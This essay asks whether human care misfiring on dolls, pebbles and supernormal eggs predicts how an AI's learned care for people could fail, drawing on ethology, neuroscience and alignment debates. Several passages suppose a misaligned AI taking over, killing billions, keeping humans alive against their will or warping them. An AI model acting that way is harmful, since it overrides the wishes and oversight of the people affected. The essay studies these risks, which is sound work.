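# Does the misfiring of human care predict how an AI's care for humans would fail? Innate cues and learned concepts

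## The argument from human misfires, the objection and the reply

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Some in the field hope that a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing will pick up some care for people. A common reason for doubt is that human nurturing often goes to the wrong object.

In July 2016, a police officer in Keene, New Hampshire, gave CPR to a doll he had mistaken for a baby. Several people had called the police about a baby left in a hot car outside a Walmart. The doll lay still in a real infant car seat with a light blanket over it, according to CBS News' *Doll Mistaken For Baby In Hot Car Prompts Police Rescue*. Lieutenant Jason Short broke the window, pulled the doll out and began CPR. KTVU's *Lifelike doll in hot car prompts police to smash window* (2016) reported that he thought it was a lifeless child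 until he started on the mouth. When he tried to put a finger in, "it was all resistance," he said in an interview quoted in STV News' *Police rescuing child trapped in hot car discover it was a doll*. The $2,000 "reborn" doll was made of silicone and was as heavy and dense as an infant. Its owner, Carolynne Seiffert, began collecting such dolls after her son died.

Cases like this bear on AI because some people propose modeling it on nurturing. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested giving AI systems something like a maternal instinct. According to Fortune (2025), he reasoned that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. If an AI's care is modeled on mothering, the ways mothering goes wrong are evidence of how that care could fail.

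Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a pessimistic lesson from the human case in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that natural selection "trained" humans for reproductive fitness, but humans ended up caring about things that correlated with fitness and hardly at all about fitness itself. They argue that an AI that people encouraged to love its parents would, at best, probably end up caring about complicated correlates of filial duty. For instance, it might keep humans alive against their will or stop them from having children.

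### Slight kindness and the narrow target

The wider argument is over how much care an AI would need to have. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one half, but he still thinks it plausible that AIs would be slightly kind. By kindness he means helping whatever weak agents happen to exist to get what they want, and he measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He argues that humans would spend well over a millionth of theirs. Since humans are also the only smart minds anyone has observed, he thinks it takes a strong argument to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. The share matters because an AI that controlled a large part of the universe could keep humanity comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources.

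Christiano also considers the idea that human kindness is only a misfire of attachment to babies and kin. He replies that developers select too, because they train AIs to do what humans like, or at least to appear kind. He sees no reason why that should produce less kindness than evolution did. If a misfire is care directed at something other than what it was selected or trained to benefit, then kindness to a stranger's child or to a cow is a misfire, but the child and the cow still benefit. To reach a frightening conclusion, a pessimist has to show that an AI's misfires would draw care away from people, not just extend it to others.

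Soares, in reply to Christiano, doubted that humans are kind in the required sense, because their help comes mixed with a wish to change whoever receives it. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the money on helping the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. Christiano thought this made the required kindness seem narrower than it is, since ordinary people who find that a creature hates their help will try some other way of helping. Soares was worried about creatures that endorse every step of a change and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. After the exchange, he was somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep humans around and warp them, whereas before he had mostly expected it to kill them.

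Yudkowsky and Soares give their fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website. They suppose, for argument's sake, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They still expect a bad result, because caring about humans in the right way is "a narrow target". One reason is that preferences distort each other. Humans who want to preserve nature would also like to remove its agonizing parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. The other reason is that "getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes are people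 too and build a paradise for them.

Neither reason involves an error like mistaking a doll for a baby. An AI that could always tell people from everything else might still go wrong in nearly all of these ways. So the argument from human misfires is only one argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, and refuting it would leave their main reasons unaffected.

They also don't trace all human sympathy to crude triggers. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they suggest that people wince at the pain of others partly because they imagine others with the same mental machinery they use to imagine themselves. This was an easy shortcut for natural selection because people share the same kind of brain. An AI doesn't have that kind of brain, which is a separate reason to doubt that it would come to care at all. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay by Soares, adds that kindness was only one of many ways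 to get the benefits it gave human ancestors.

### The three arguments

A cue is a simple perceptible feature, such as size, speckling or a cry, that triggers a response whatever the object is. Birds that prefer an exaggerated fake egg to their own are responding to cues. A concept is a learned representation used to judge what a thing is, based on many kinds of evidence and background knowledge.

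The argument from human misfires, or the analogy, runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured human care because it benefited the carer's own children and close kin.
2. Human care nonetheless often goes to other things, dolls among them.
3. Training shapes an AI's motives in a similarly indirect way, by favouring certain behaviour without writing in a goal.
4. So any care that an AI picked up from human data would also go to something other than the people it was meant for.

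The argument depends mostly on the claim that training resembles selection, which many people reject. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues that human evolution gives very little usable evidence about how AIs will turn out, and that the way a single human learns is a much better guide. Also, even if human care often misfires, it doesn't follow that an AI's care would. Most parental care does reach children, and the Keene doll made the news because rescues like that are rare.

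The objection, or the disanalogy, grants that human care misfires and disputes the reason:

1. Human care misfires because inborn cues set it off, and cues are crude.
2. A model that learns from language acquires a rich concept of a person.
3. Care could attach to that concept instead of to cues.
4. So the misfires of human care are no guide to how the model's care would fail.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that selection could never have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict a vast body of text in pretraining, and to do that it has to grasp what people mean by words like "honesty" and "harmlessness". It therefore has these concepts before later training shapes much of its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks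 this makes the concepts more likely to structure its motives, though he doesn't treat this as settled.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same idea in *If AIs are trained on human data...*, another page on the book's website. On whether such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, they write, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They say human concepts may well be involved in whatever drives the system, but this falls far short of making it steer toward those concepts as humans mean them.

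Even if every premise of the disanalogy holds, it only removes one reason to expect an AI's care to fail, without showing that the care would succeed. It also applies only to care that a system learns. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, responded to Hinton by proposing to hardwire objectives into AI systems, including empathy and many simple rules such as not running people over. In TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he calls these the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. A system built that way might respond to the wrong cues, as human care does, depending on how it decided what counted as a person.

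The reply to the disanalogy is that cues and concepts do differ, but concepts have a weakness too. This reply uses the broader notion of a learned recogniser, which is any system, in a brain or a machine, that has learned from examples to score inputs as members of a category. An extreme input is one that a recogniser scores very highly even though it is unlike the recogniser's training examples.

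1. A model's concept of a person works, at least in part, as a learned recogniser.
2. Learned recognisers have extreme inputs.
3. A system that searches hard enough for whatever its recogniser scores highest will tend to arrive at extreme inputs.
4. So care attached to a learned concept could also end up on a distorted stand-in for people.

The usual evidence that learned recognisers have such weak points is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the recogniser misjudges it. The next step, about searching, depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely a person or system searches for options that score highly. Somebody deciding which of six neighbours to help with the shopping applies almost none, while a system that could design new kinds of beings and choose which to look after would apply a great deal. Oliver Habryka,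 who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this worry when he joined the exchange between Christiano and Soares. He expected that an AI's consideration for something human-like would take an exaggerated ideal of a human as its reference point, and that he would count few such ideals as human. For a language model, he gave the very speculative example of a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.

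The reply doesn't rescue the analogy, though the two reach nearly the same conclusion. Innate cues fail on ordinary objects, so a carer that relies on them will misfire in everyday life. The extreme inputs that fool a learned recogniser usually have to be found, by an adversary or by the system's own search. Without such a search, a recogniser can rarely encounter these inputs even if a great many exist.

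### Telling the two kinds of care apart

A working test for which mechanism produces a caring response is whether the response stops when the carer learns what the object is. Cue-triggered care tends to continue because the cues are still there, whereas concept-mediated care depends on what the carer judges the object to be, so it changes when that judgement changes.

By this test, Lieutenant Short's care was concept-mediated. The car seat, the blanket, the heat and the callers all pointed to a baby, but the doll's mouth gave him evidence that outweighed the rest, and he realized it was a false alarm. Seiffert's care was cue-triggered. She had known all along that she owned a doll, and no fact about silicone was going to change how she felt. She wrote afterwards that she had been excited to have this type of doll and "wanted her with me", and she made a sticker for her car window so that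 nobody else would be confused.

Persistence does not prove that the attachment responds to cues, however. A bereaved mother may treasure a doll as a reminder of her son, in which case her attachment does depend on what she takes the doll to be. Persistence is evidence for cues only once such explanations have been ruled out.

The test also has a limitation on the other side, which may be more important for AI. Short discovered his mistake because he was holding the doll and noticed that its mouth was wrong. If the fake had been good enough, he would never have found out, and he would have kept caring for the doll even though his care was concept-mediated throughout. Passing the test shows that care follows judgement, but it doesn't show how good that judgement is, which is what the reply about extreme inputs calls into question.

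### Three questions in one dispute

Whether an AI would "really" care about humans involves at least three questions, though people on both sides tend to argue as if there were only one: whether the system has a good concept of a person, whether its care is attached to that concept, and whether anything pushes it towards inputs where the concept fails. The disanalogy holds only if the answer to the first two is yes. The reply is compatible with a yes to both, but it holds only if the answer to the third is also yes.

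A system can have the concept without the care, as a confidence trickster may understand people very well without caring about them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their page on filial duty that an AI could understand exactly what humans mean by the term and still care about its own, very different version. Evidence that language models understand people therefore helps show that they have the concept, but it does little to settle whether they care about people.

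Care can also be attached to a flawed concept without doing harm, as long as nothing searches for the flaws. A $2,000 doll fooled Short because his concept of a baby had a weak point, but a police officer's work doesn't require him to look for such dolls. Carlsmith makes a similar point about image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike those in their training, although adversarial examples fool them in ways that would not fool a human.

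Carlsmith accepts that if a system optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes, small errors in its values would lead to a world nearly worthless by human standards. He would avoid building such a system and aim for AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Their behaviour on the dangerous inputs they actually meet is then what matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in training is fairly weak evidence of what an AI will do once it is much smarter and has vastly more options. Much of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about how hard such an AI will end up searching through those options, and a better concept of a person would not settle that.

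## How cue-triggered care works and why it misfires

The clearest examples of cue-triggered care come from ground-nesting birds, whose eggs can easily roll out of the nest. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside the nest, she fixes her eyes on it, stretches her neck out over it and rolls it back with the underside of her beak. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she still draws her head back to the nest.

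Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), analysed this movement in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) and split it into two parts. The instinctive pattern is the pull towards the nest, which is much the same every time. The taxis is a set of small sideways movements that keep the egg from slipping off the beak. These movements respond to the egg's wobbling, so they stop if the egg disappears, but the pull continues once it has started. Ethologists came to call a sequence like this, which runs to its end once triggered, a fixed action pattern.

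The empty pull wastes a few seconds, but a bird can lose much more if the wrong object triggers the pull, because she may then fetch it and sit on it.

### What sets the response off

Tinbergen (1948) argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that an innate response is always a reaction to only a few parts of a situation, even when the animal senses the rest. He called those parts sign stimuli, and he supposed that each innate response has its own mechanism in the nervous system that reacts to them, the innate releasing mechanism. In one of his examples, the sign stimulus is the red breast of the English robin. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, which looks far more like a robin but still has a brown breast.

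Lorenz used "releaser" more narrowly, for a structure or movement that evolved purely to send such signals to other members of the species. This includes the robin's red breast but not the roundness of an egg, although birds respond to it. Tinbergen reported that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate all kinds of rounded objects of widely varying size and colour.

Wild gulls do this without help from experimenters. Conover, in *Foreign Objects in Bird Nests* (1985), examined 2,182 nests of ring-billed gulls in the north-western United States and found round foreign objects, usually pebbles, in 3.8% of them. Where pebbles littered the ground, the figure was 6.7%. He moved 20 of these objects a few inches outside the nests, and within 12 hours the gulls had rolled 40% of them back, compared with 67% of real eggs. With so few objects, the difference was not statistically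 significant. He also removed all the eggs from 23 nests, 11 of which still held pebbles or similar objects. Four days later, gulls were still incubating 8 of those 11 nests and none of the 12 empty ones.

Conover concluded that the gulls mistake the stones for eggs. The gulls sat on their stones for days, even though the stones were on average only 2.9 cm deep and a ring-billed gull's egg is about 4.2 cm deep. Lieutenant Short's mistake in Keene was different, because he stopped as soon as he felt the doll's mouth. Nobody can tell a gull that its egg is a pebble, so the closest test of whether its care survives better information is whether long contact with the object changes its response. In most of these nests, long contact did not change the response.

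### How the cues add up

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, set out to measure how much each feature of an egg matters to herring gulls. Over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, he and his colleagues at Groningen offered gulls a choice between two model eggs at a time, according to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. Baerends decorated about two hundred model eggs for this work. They mainly measured whether a gull would roll a model back into its nest.

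The group published the results in *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, a monograph that Baerends and Rudolf Drent edited in 1982. The ethologist Juan Delius summarized the main preferences in a review:

- **Size.** The models ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, and the gulls were more likely to retrieve the bigger ones. There was also a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest models.
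- **Shape.** Models that were too broad or too long did slightly worse than normal ones. Cylinders and prisms also did worse than egg shapes, but gulls still retrieved and incubated them.
- **Background colour.** Gulls liked green best, then brown, yellow, blue and red. The worst colours even made them give up incubating.
- **Speckling.** Gulls preferred many small, dark speckles on a light background.

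*Baerends' eggs*, a popular account from the University of Groningen's museum, describes gulls as caring little about an egg's dots or colour and a great deal about its shape and size. That may be fair as a rough ranking of the cues, but colour matters too if a bad colour can end incubation.

When the researchers varied several features at once, each feature seemed to add its own contribution to the total, whatever the others were. Ethologists call this heterogeneous summation. As a formula, the strength of the response to an object is

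response = size + shape + colour + speckling

where each term is the number of points that the object earns on that cue. If the rule holds, changing a model from brown to green should add as many points to a small model as to a large one. A surplus on one cue can also make up for a shortage on another. No term in the sum depends on whether the features belong together in a real egg.

The points in the following table are invented to show how this works.

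| Cue | Gull's own egg | Pebble | Plain red model, normal size | Green model, half as big again, densely speckled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Background colour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Speckling | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

Suppose a gull retrieves any object that scores above 5, and chooses the highest-scoring one when it finds several. It would retrieve any of these objects if it found them one at a time, but it would choose the green model over its own egg. The plain red model could also outscore the real egg, but only if it got more than 8 points for size.

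The Groningen group built an egg very like the green model. It was 50% larger than a real egg, with normal proportions, a green background and dense, dark speckling. Gulls preferred it to real eggs, which makes it a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one because it exaggerates a cue.

However, the standard models were less effective than the natural eggs they were designed to imitate, and Delius thought the monograph didn't adequately explain why. If the gulls had responded only to the four cues, a faithful copy should have worked as well as a real egg, so they were presumably also responding to something the researchers hadn't copied. Delius also complained that the researchers hadn't explained their testing procedure, which they compared to "playing chess with the gulls", well enough for others to repeat it easily. So the order of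 the preferences is probably more reliable than any exact weights.

### Why bigger stays better

Natural selection didn't produce gulls that like their own eggs best, and the usual explanation is that selection only removes mistakes that animals actually make. A gull that always prefers the bigger object and a gull that prefers whatever is closest to normal egg size would both choose an egg over a smaller pebble. They would choose differently only when something egg-like and larger than an egg turned up, which hardly ever happened where gulls evolved. The two gulls would have raised the same number of chicks, so nothing favoured the more exact preference, and the size cue never gained an upper limit.

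Even with objects that gulls did meet, a gull that is unsure does better to fetch the object. Conover pointed out that it loses little by adopting a pebble but a lot by leaving one of its own eggs out in the cold.

If this explanation is right, birds should be choosier where accepting the wrong egg is common and harmful. American robins are a good case because brown-headed cowbirds lay eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins* found that robins rejected model eggs more often when they were beige, spotted or small, like a cowbird's, than when they were large, plain and blue-green, like their own. In the study's statistical model, a beige background multiplied the odds of rejection by roughly 45, spots by about 30 and small size by about 9. The robins still judge by simple cues, but these cues distinguish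 cowbird eggs from their own.

The explanation works less well for colour. Brown was close to the most common background colour of the gulls' real eggs, but the gulls still preferred green. Delius noted that herring gulls are under no pressure to recognize their eggs very precisely, but he was surprised that such arbitrary preferences were so definite. This lack of selection pressure can explain why an odd preference survived, but not why the gulls prefer green.

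Exaggerating a cue does not always strengthen the response. The gulls seemed to fear very large models, which shows that a second response can limit the response to the cue. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. The parents did not bring more, and the males brought food less often. Only experiments on a particular cue in a particular species can show whether exaggerating it strengthens the response, and up to what point.

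### How fixed the responses are

Early ethologists treated these responses as more fixed than they are. In 1948 Tinbergen held that only innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli, and that many if not all learned responses depend on a quite different kind of stimulus. He had striking evidence that learning was unnecessary, since a male stickleback raised without ever seeing another stickleback reacted to a model's red belly just as other males did.

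In a contrasting case from the same article, Alfred Seitz found that a male cichlid fish reared alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males with normal experience never courted any model, however accurate. Experience had made the response much more selective. The Groningen gulls also learned to prefer retrieving peculiar models that the researchers had made them incubate, unless this went against a strong existing preference. By 1982 the Groningen group had rejected the innate releasing mechanism as an explanation of their results in favour of an explanatory model of their own.

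Other scientists had attacked the theory much earlier. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, recounts that critics objected to the assumption of innateness and to Tinbergen's picture of instinct as something like a hydraulic machine, and that he largely conceded. *Tinbergen revisited* points out that in the original data from one of his best-known experiments, herring gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one like the patch on a parent's yellow beak. People often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red.

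Some biases appear before an animal has had much chance to learn. In one experiment in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, 35 of the 46 newly hatched chicks that made a choice went first to the larger of two red objects. But a second experiment found no significant preference for the larger stimulus.

The disanalogy starts from the premise that the cues behind human care are inborn and crude. The bird experiments strongly support the idea that cues are crude, but give less support to the idea that they are wholly inborn. A crude cue can be partly learned, and learning can itself produce exaggerated responses. So a response shaped by experience may still misfire in this way.

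### Human responses to infant faces

Lorenz proposed in 1943 that people have a response of this kind to babies. His "baby schema" was a list of features that make something look cute and make people want to look after it: a large head with a domed forehead, large eyes set low, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024) note in their critical review, *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, that he thought young animals were cute in proportion to how many of these features they had and how effective the features were, so he didn't consider all of them cute. This is close to the summation rule for eggs.

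The best-known controlled test is by Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009). They altered photographs of 17 infants to make a more babyish version of each, with a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and a less babyish version with the opposite changes. The analysis covered 62 students who rated how cute each infant was and 44 others who rated how much they would like to take care of it, both on a five-point scale. On average, the more babyish version was rated highest on both questions, the untouched photograph second and the less babyish version lowest. Women and men gave similar cuteness ratings, but only the women wanted to take care of the more babyish version significantly more than the untouched one.

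An altered face that draws a stronger response than the real one resembles the green egg in a milder form. But the researchers kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average to keep the faces looking normal. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to these cues within the natural range, but not whether the response keeps rising beyond it.

The response spreads well beyond human babies. Archer and Monton (2010), in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, asked 163 people, most of them pet owners, to rate the attractiveness of faces from 1 to 7. Human infants averaged 5.64 and puppies 5.66. Teddy bears with infant features scored 4.24, slightly above the 3.93 for teddy bears without them, although one of the two pairs of bears accounted for the whole difference. The study used only two photographs of each kind, so the exact scores could easily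 depend on which puppies or babies the researchers chose. The 57 participants in *Isn't It Cute* even responded more warmly to car fronts with babyish changes such as enlarged headlights.

In other ways, people fit the pattern from the bird experiments less well. Kawaguchi and Waller report that several studies found only a weak link between eye size alone and cuteness, and that cuteness also depends on how the features fit together, not just on the sum of their separate effects. They are also unsure whether the response is inborn. Children between three and six already rate babyish faces as cuter, but their culture may have influenced them by then. Infants of three and a half and six months looked longer at adults than at other infants. As far as Kawaguchi and Waller know, no one has tested whether the facial features that people find cute have the same effect on other species.

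These experiments also include nothing like the goose's roll. The students in Glocker's study, who were 19 on average, had four seconds to look at each stranger's baby and click on a number. Their ratings show a passing inclination to care, and we can learn very little from them about the love of a parent who has spent years with a child. Parents may differ from other people. In Archer and Monton's study, parents rated human infants as more attractive than non-parents did, but the two groups didn't differ on the other faces with infant features. Brain scans have given mixed results. In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009), 16 childless women showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, when they looked at more babyish faces. Kawaguchi and Waller report that two studies of mothers by another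 group found no such difference, but add that nobody has yet shown that being a parent is the reason.

Cues seem to matter somewhat to real parents. Kawaguchi and Waller cite research in which mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive babies tended towards routine caregiving. *Personality descriptions influence perceived cuteness of children and nurturing motivation toward them* cites a similar finding that mothers of babies with a cleft lip were less responsive to them. These are correlations, and a cleft lip can affect a mother and baby in many ways besides making the baby less cute. Cues also don't seem to control parental care the way they control a gull's retrieval of an egg, since the mothers of less attractive babies in the first study still looked after them, though less playfully.

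## How human care gets from cues to people

The gull experiments measured responses to objects in front of the bird. People also care about those they can't see or hear. They worry about a friend abroad, and they send money to strangers after reading about an earthquake. The text of a news report doesn't present inborn cues such as large eyes or chubby cheeks, so if this kind of care depends on those cues, something must connect them to the people described. If that link is a learned concept, the failures of human care may be a better guide to an AI's than the contrast between innate cues and learned concepts suggests.

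### Why genes can't point at a concept

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, compares natural selection to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a good concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which parts of the network will encode it, so nobody can write a program in advance that detects when the concept is in use. Turner argues that, for the same reason, genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about family and then makes them feel protective. People form their concepts of death, cheating and family during their own lives, and the neurons involved will differ from one person to the next.

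On his account, genes can attach reactions to sensory signals. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so an inborn detector for cute faces could take its input from them and trigger a reward. Lorenz's baby schema could work this way, but a response to the concept of a person could not.

Perhaps concepts form in predictable places, if every brain learns edges, then shapes, then people, each in its usual region. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person is probably in a different place than in sighted people, yet they also care about others. He has more than once revised his estimate of the probability that genes have direct access to several such concepts, but it has stayed between 3% and 8%.

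One commenter thought Turner was too pessimistic. Genes wouldn't need to specify where the brain stores a concept, the commenter argued, if they could encode a few compressed examples of it. Once the brain had developed, it could connect the inborn reaction to whichever neuron responded most strongly to those examples. The examples would only have to distinguish the right concept from the others the brain had learned, not define its boundaries. The commenter offered this as an aid to intuition, not as a literal account of brains, and thought it would explain why the things people seem hardwired to care about become so unclear in unusual cases. Turner accepted that it was possible in principle. He compared it to the many alignment ideas that nobody can immediately refute but that fail when tried.

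This disagreement matters less than it seems to for the question of misfires, because on both views the inborn contribution is small and rough, and the brain learns the concept of a person.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, raised a more basic challenge. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope had built the argument into shard theory, which holds that people learn their values as habits tied to particular situations, and that crude inborn reward circuits shape the learning. Miller called this close to a blank-slate view and said it conflicted with behaviour genetics. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, was 49%, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. Miller listed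 parenting behaviour, empathy and prosociality among the heritable traits. He also objected that evolution never has to "scan" a finished organ to build it, because if it did, genes couldn't produce a heart or a retina either.

Pope answered that shard theory is about how genes influence values and implies little about how much. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait. He said the obstacle is connecting a hardwired circuit to something whose location depends on learning, which building a heart doesn't require.

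Miller's figures show that genes affect how much people care, which both sides accept. If one child's reward circuits respond more strongly than another's to a smiling face, she might grow up kinder, and a twin study would count her kindness as partly heritable even though no gene specified the concept of a person. Miller also pointed out that the heritability of prosocial behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven, when a blank-slate theory would predict a fall. In reply, the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that people with similar inborn rewards may need time to find the ways of living that suit them.

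### Imprinting, or how a cue can train a recogniser

Byrnes has spent years on the problem that Turner's argument leaves unsolved. If everything people know about each other is learned, the brain stores it as an enormous unlabelled record, yet particular entries reliably cause pride, envy or pity. Byrnes calls the question of how this happens the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he first works through a simpler case, filial imprinting.

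A gosling that sees a conspicuous object between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching will follow it around from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes proposes that this happens in three steps:

1. An inborn detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like in the gosling's view. It can't be very discriminating, since a boot will do.
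2. Whenever the detector responds, it sends a teaching signal to a part of the brain that learns. This part adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. When the critical period ends, the teaching signals stop for good. The gosling now has a recogniser for one particular object, and its output triggers a reward for staying close to that object.

Byrnes thinks this is plausible but says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply. If he is right, imprinting doesn't fit neatly under either cue or concept. The gosling's recogniser is learned and much more exact than the inborn detector that trained it. A gosling that has imprinted on its mother won't follow a boot, even though a boot would have satisfied the detector a day earlier. But a gosling that imprinted on a boot will follow it, and a more exact recogniser only makes it do so more faithfully. This mistake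 happened during training, whereas a gull makes its mistake when it meets a pebble.

### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes extended this approach to people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 online essay. He divides the brain into two systems linked by four mechanisms. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out more or less random and learns throughout life. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares it to an untrained neural network. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired, and its reward signals shape what the Learning Subsystem learns.

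Byrnes's model begins with crude inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. He supposes that they all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem. He calls this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is another member of the same species. The detectors make mistakes because they respond to simple patterns of shape and movement, just as an inborn spider detector will react to a centipede and miss a spider that is sitting still.

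Next come the predictors. A predictor takes in whatever the person is currently thinking and learns to guess whether an inborn reaction is about to occur. Its learning follows a simple rule, which in outline is

error = inborn reaction − prediction

adjustment = learning rate × error

Someone who has often felt a jolt at the sight of a spider will have a predictor that responds to the idea of spiders. The predictor's output can set off the jolt, so people get nervous when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them. Likewise, thinking about a friend can switch on the conspecific flag even when the friend isn't there.

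A predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If a spider appears while somebody is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor might link Taylor Swift with fear. Byrnes's third mechanism prevents this. The inborn reaction forces attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and the learning rate is close to zero unless the person is attending to what they see. So the predictor mostly learns from thoughts about the thing that set off the detector.

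The last mechanism detects other people's feelings. Normally a person's sense of their own feelings has to match the signals coming from their body. Byrnes proposes that when the conspecific flag switches on, the brain ignores those signals for a fraction of a second. The person's idea of a feeling then shifts to fit the rest of their thoughts, which at that moment are about somebody else. If the boss looks stressed, the idea of stress becomes active. A predictor that learned from the person's own stress now responds to the boss's, and because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat the feeling as belonging to someone else. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster than what people ordinarily mean by empathy, and it can lead to envy or gloating as easily as to kindness.

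Whether it leads to kindness depends on what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. Roughly,

reward = importance × friendliness × apparent pleasure

where friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative if the other person seems to be suffering. A friend's suffering therefore feels bad. An enemy's feels good, because two negatives make a positive. Importance measures how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person.

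Byrnes is less sure of the later parts of this story. He calls the division into two subsystems, the inborn detectors and the predictors, "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the brief simulations, which were newer ideas. He says the compassion/spite circuit is much more speculative, and oversimplified at best, and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus the conspecific flag is. Two years later he published a paper version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which draws on research into the brain areas involved, but he still presents the result as a sketch. Not everyone shares his confidence in the first parts. Miller, for one, doubts that the cortex starts out anything like random.

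### A letter from a stranger

Suppose that Anna reads a letter from Tomas, a stranger whose daughter is in hospital. She has never seen his face or heard his voice. On Byrnes's model, she could come to feel for him as follows:

1. When Anna was a baby, faces and voices set off her inborn detectors and drew her attention. Her predictors learned which thoughts went with the conspecific flag.
2. As she grew up, her thoughts about people came to include names, stories and memories of people who weren't there. These have a lot in common with her thoughts about people in the room, so they switch on the flag too. Tomas's letter now does the same.
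3. For a moment, her brain ignores the signals from her own body. Her idea of a feeling settles on what fits the letter, which is fear and exhaustion.
4. A predictor that learned from Anna's own bad nights responds with displeasure, although she is sitting comfortably on her sofa.
5. Anna has no reason to see Tomas as an enemy, so his apparent displeasure feels bad to her. She wants his daughter to recover.

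Anna's wish to help Tomas persists, although no face or voice ever accompanies letters like this one and her brain might be expected to learn that they have nothing to do with her. Byrnes discusses this problem in a follow-up essay, *Social drives 1*, using the fear of spiders as an example. If the inborn reward for avoiding spiders depended only on seeing them, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He argues that they don't because the predictors come before the reward. Believing that a spider is nearby causes a real bad feeling, which maintains the fear. In the same way, Anna feels a real pang each time she believes that Tomas is suffering, and this maintains her wish to help him.

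If Anna finds out that a fraudster wrote the letter and there is no daughter, most of her sympathy should disappear. By the working test from the Keene case, her care is concept-mediated. But cues trained that care, and without that training the letter would not have moved her. Cues and concepts both explain Anna's care, at different points in her life, although the disanalogy treats them as rival explanations.

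This kind of care goes wrong in its own ways. *Social drives 1* cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, as an example of sympathy that Byrnes thinks was unwarranted. LaMDA had no face, so Lemoine's sympathy arose from language and a mistaken judgement. The essay discusses the absence of sympathy at greater length. People may not think about the sufferer at all, or may see them as an enemy, as unimportant, or as a kind of automaton. Because sympathy hurts, people also have a motive to bring these failures about, most easily by looking away. The gulls in the experiments had no such motive, since a gull gains nothing by failing to recognize its own egg.

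### Values made of words

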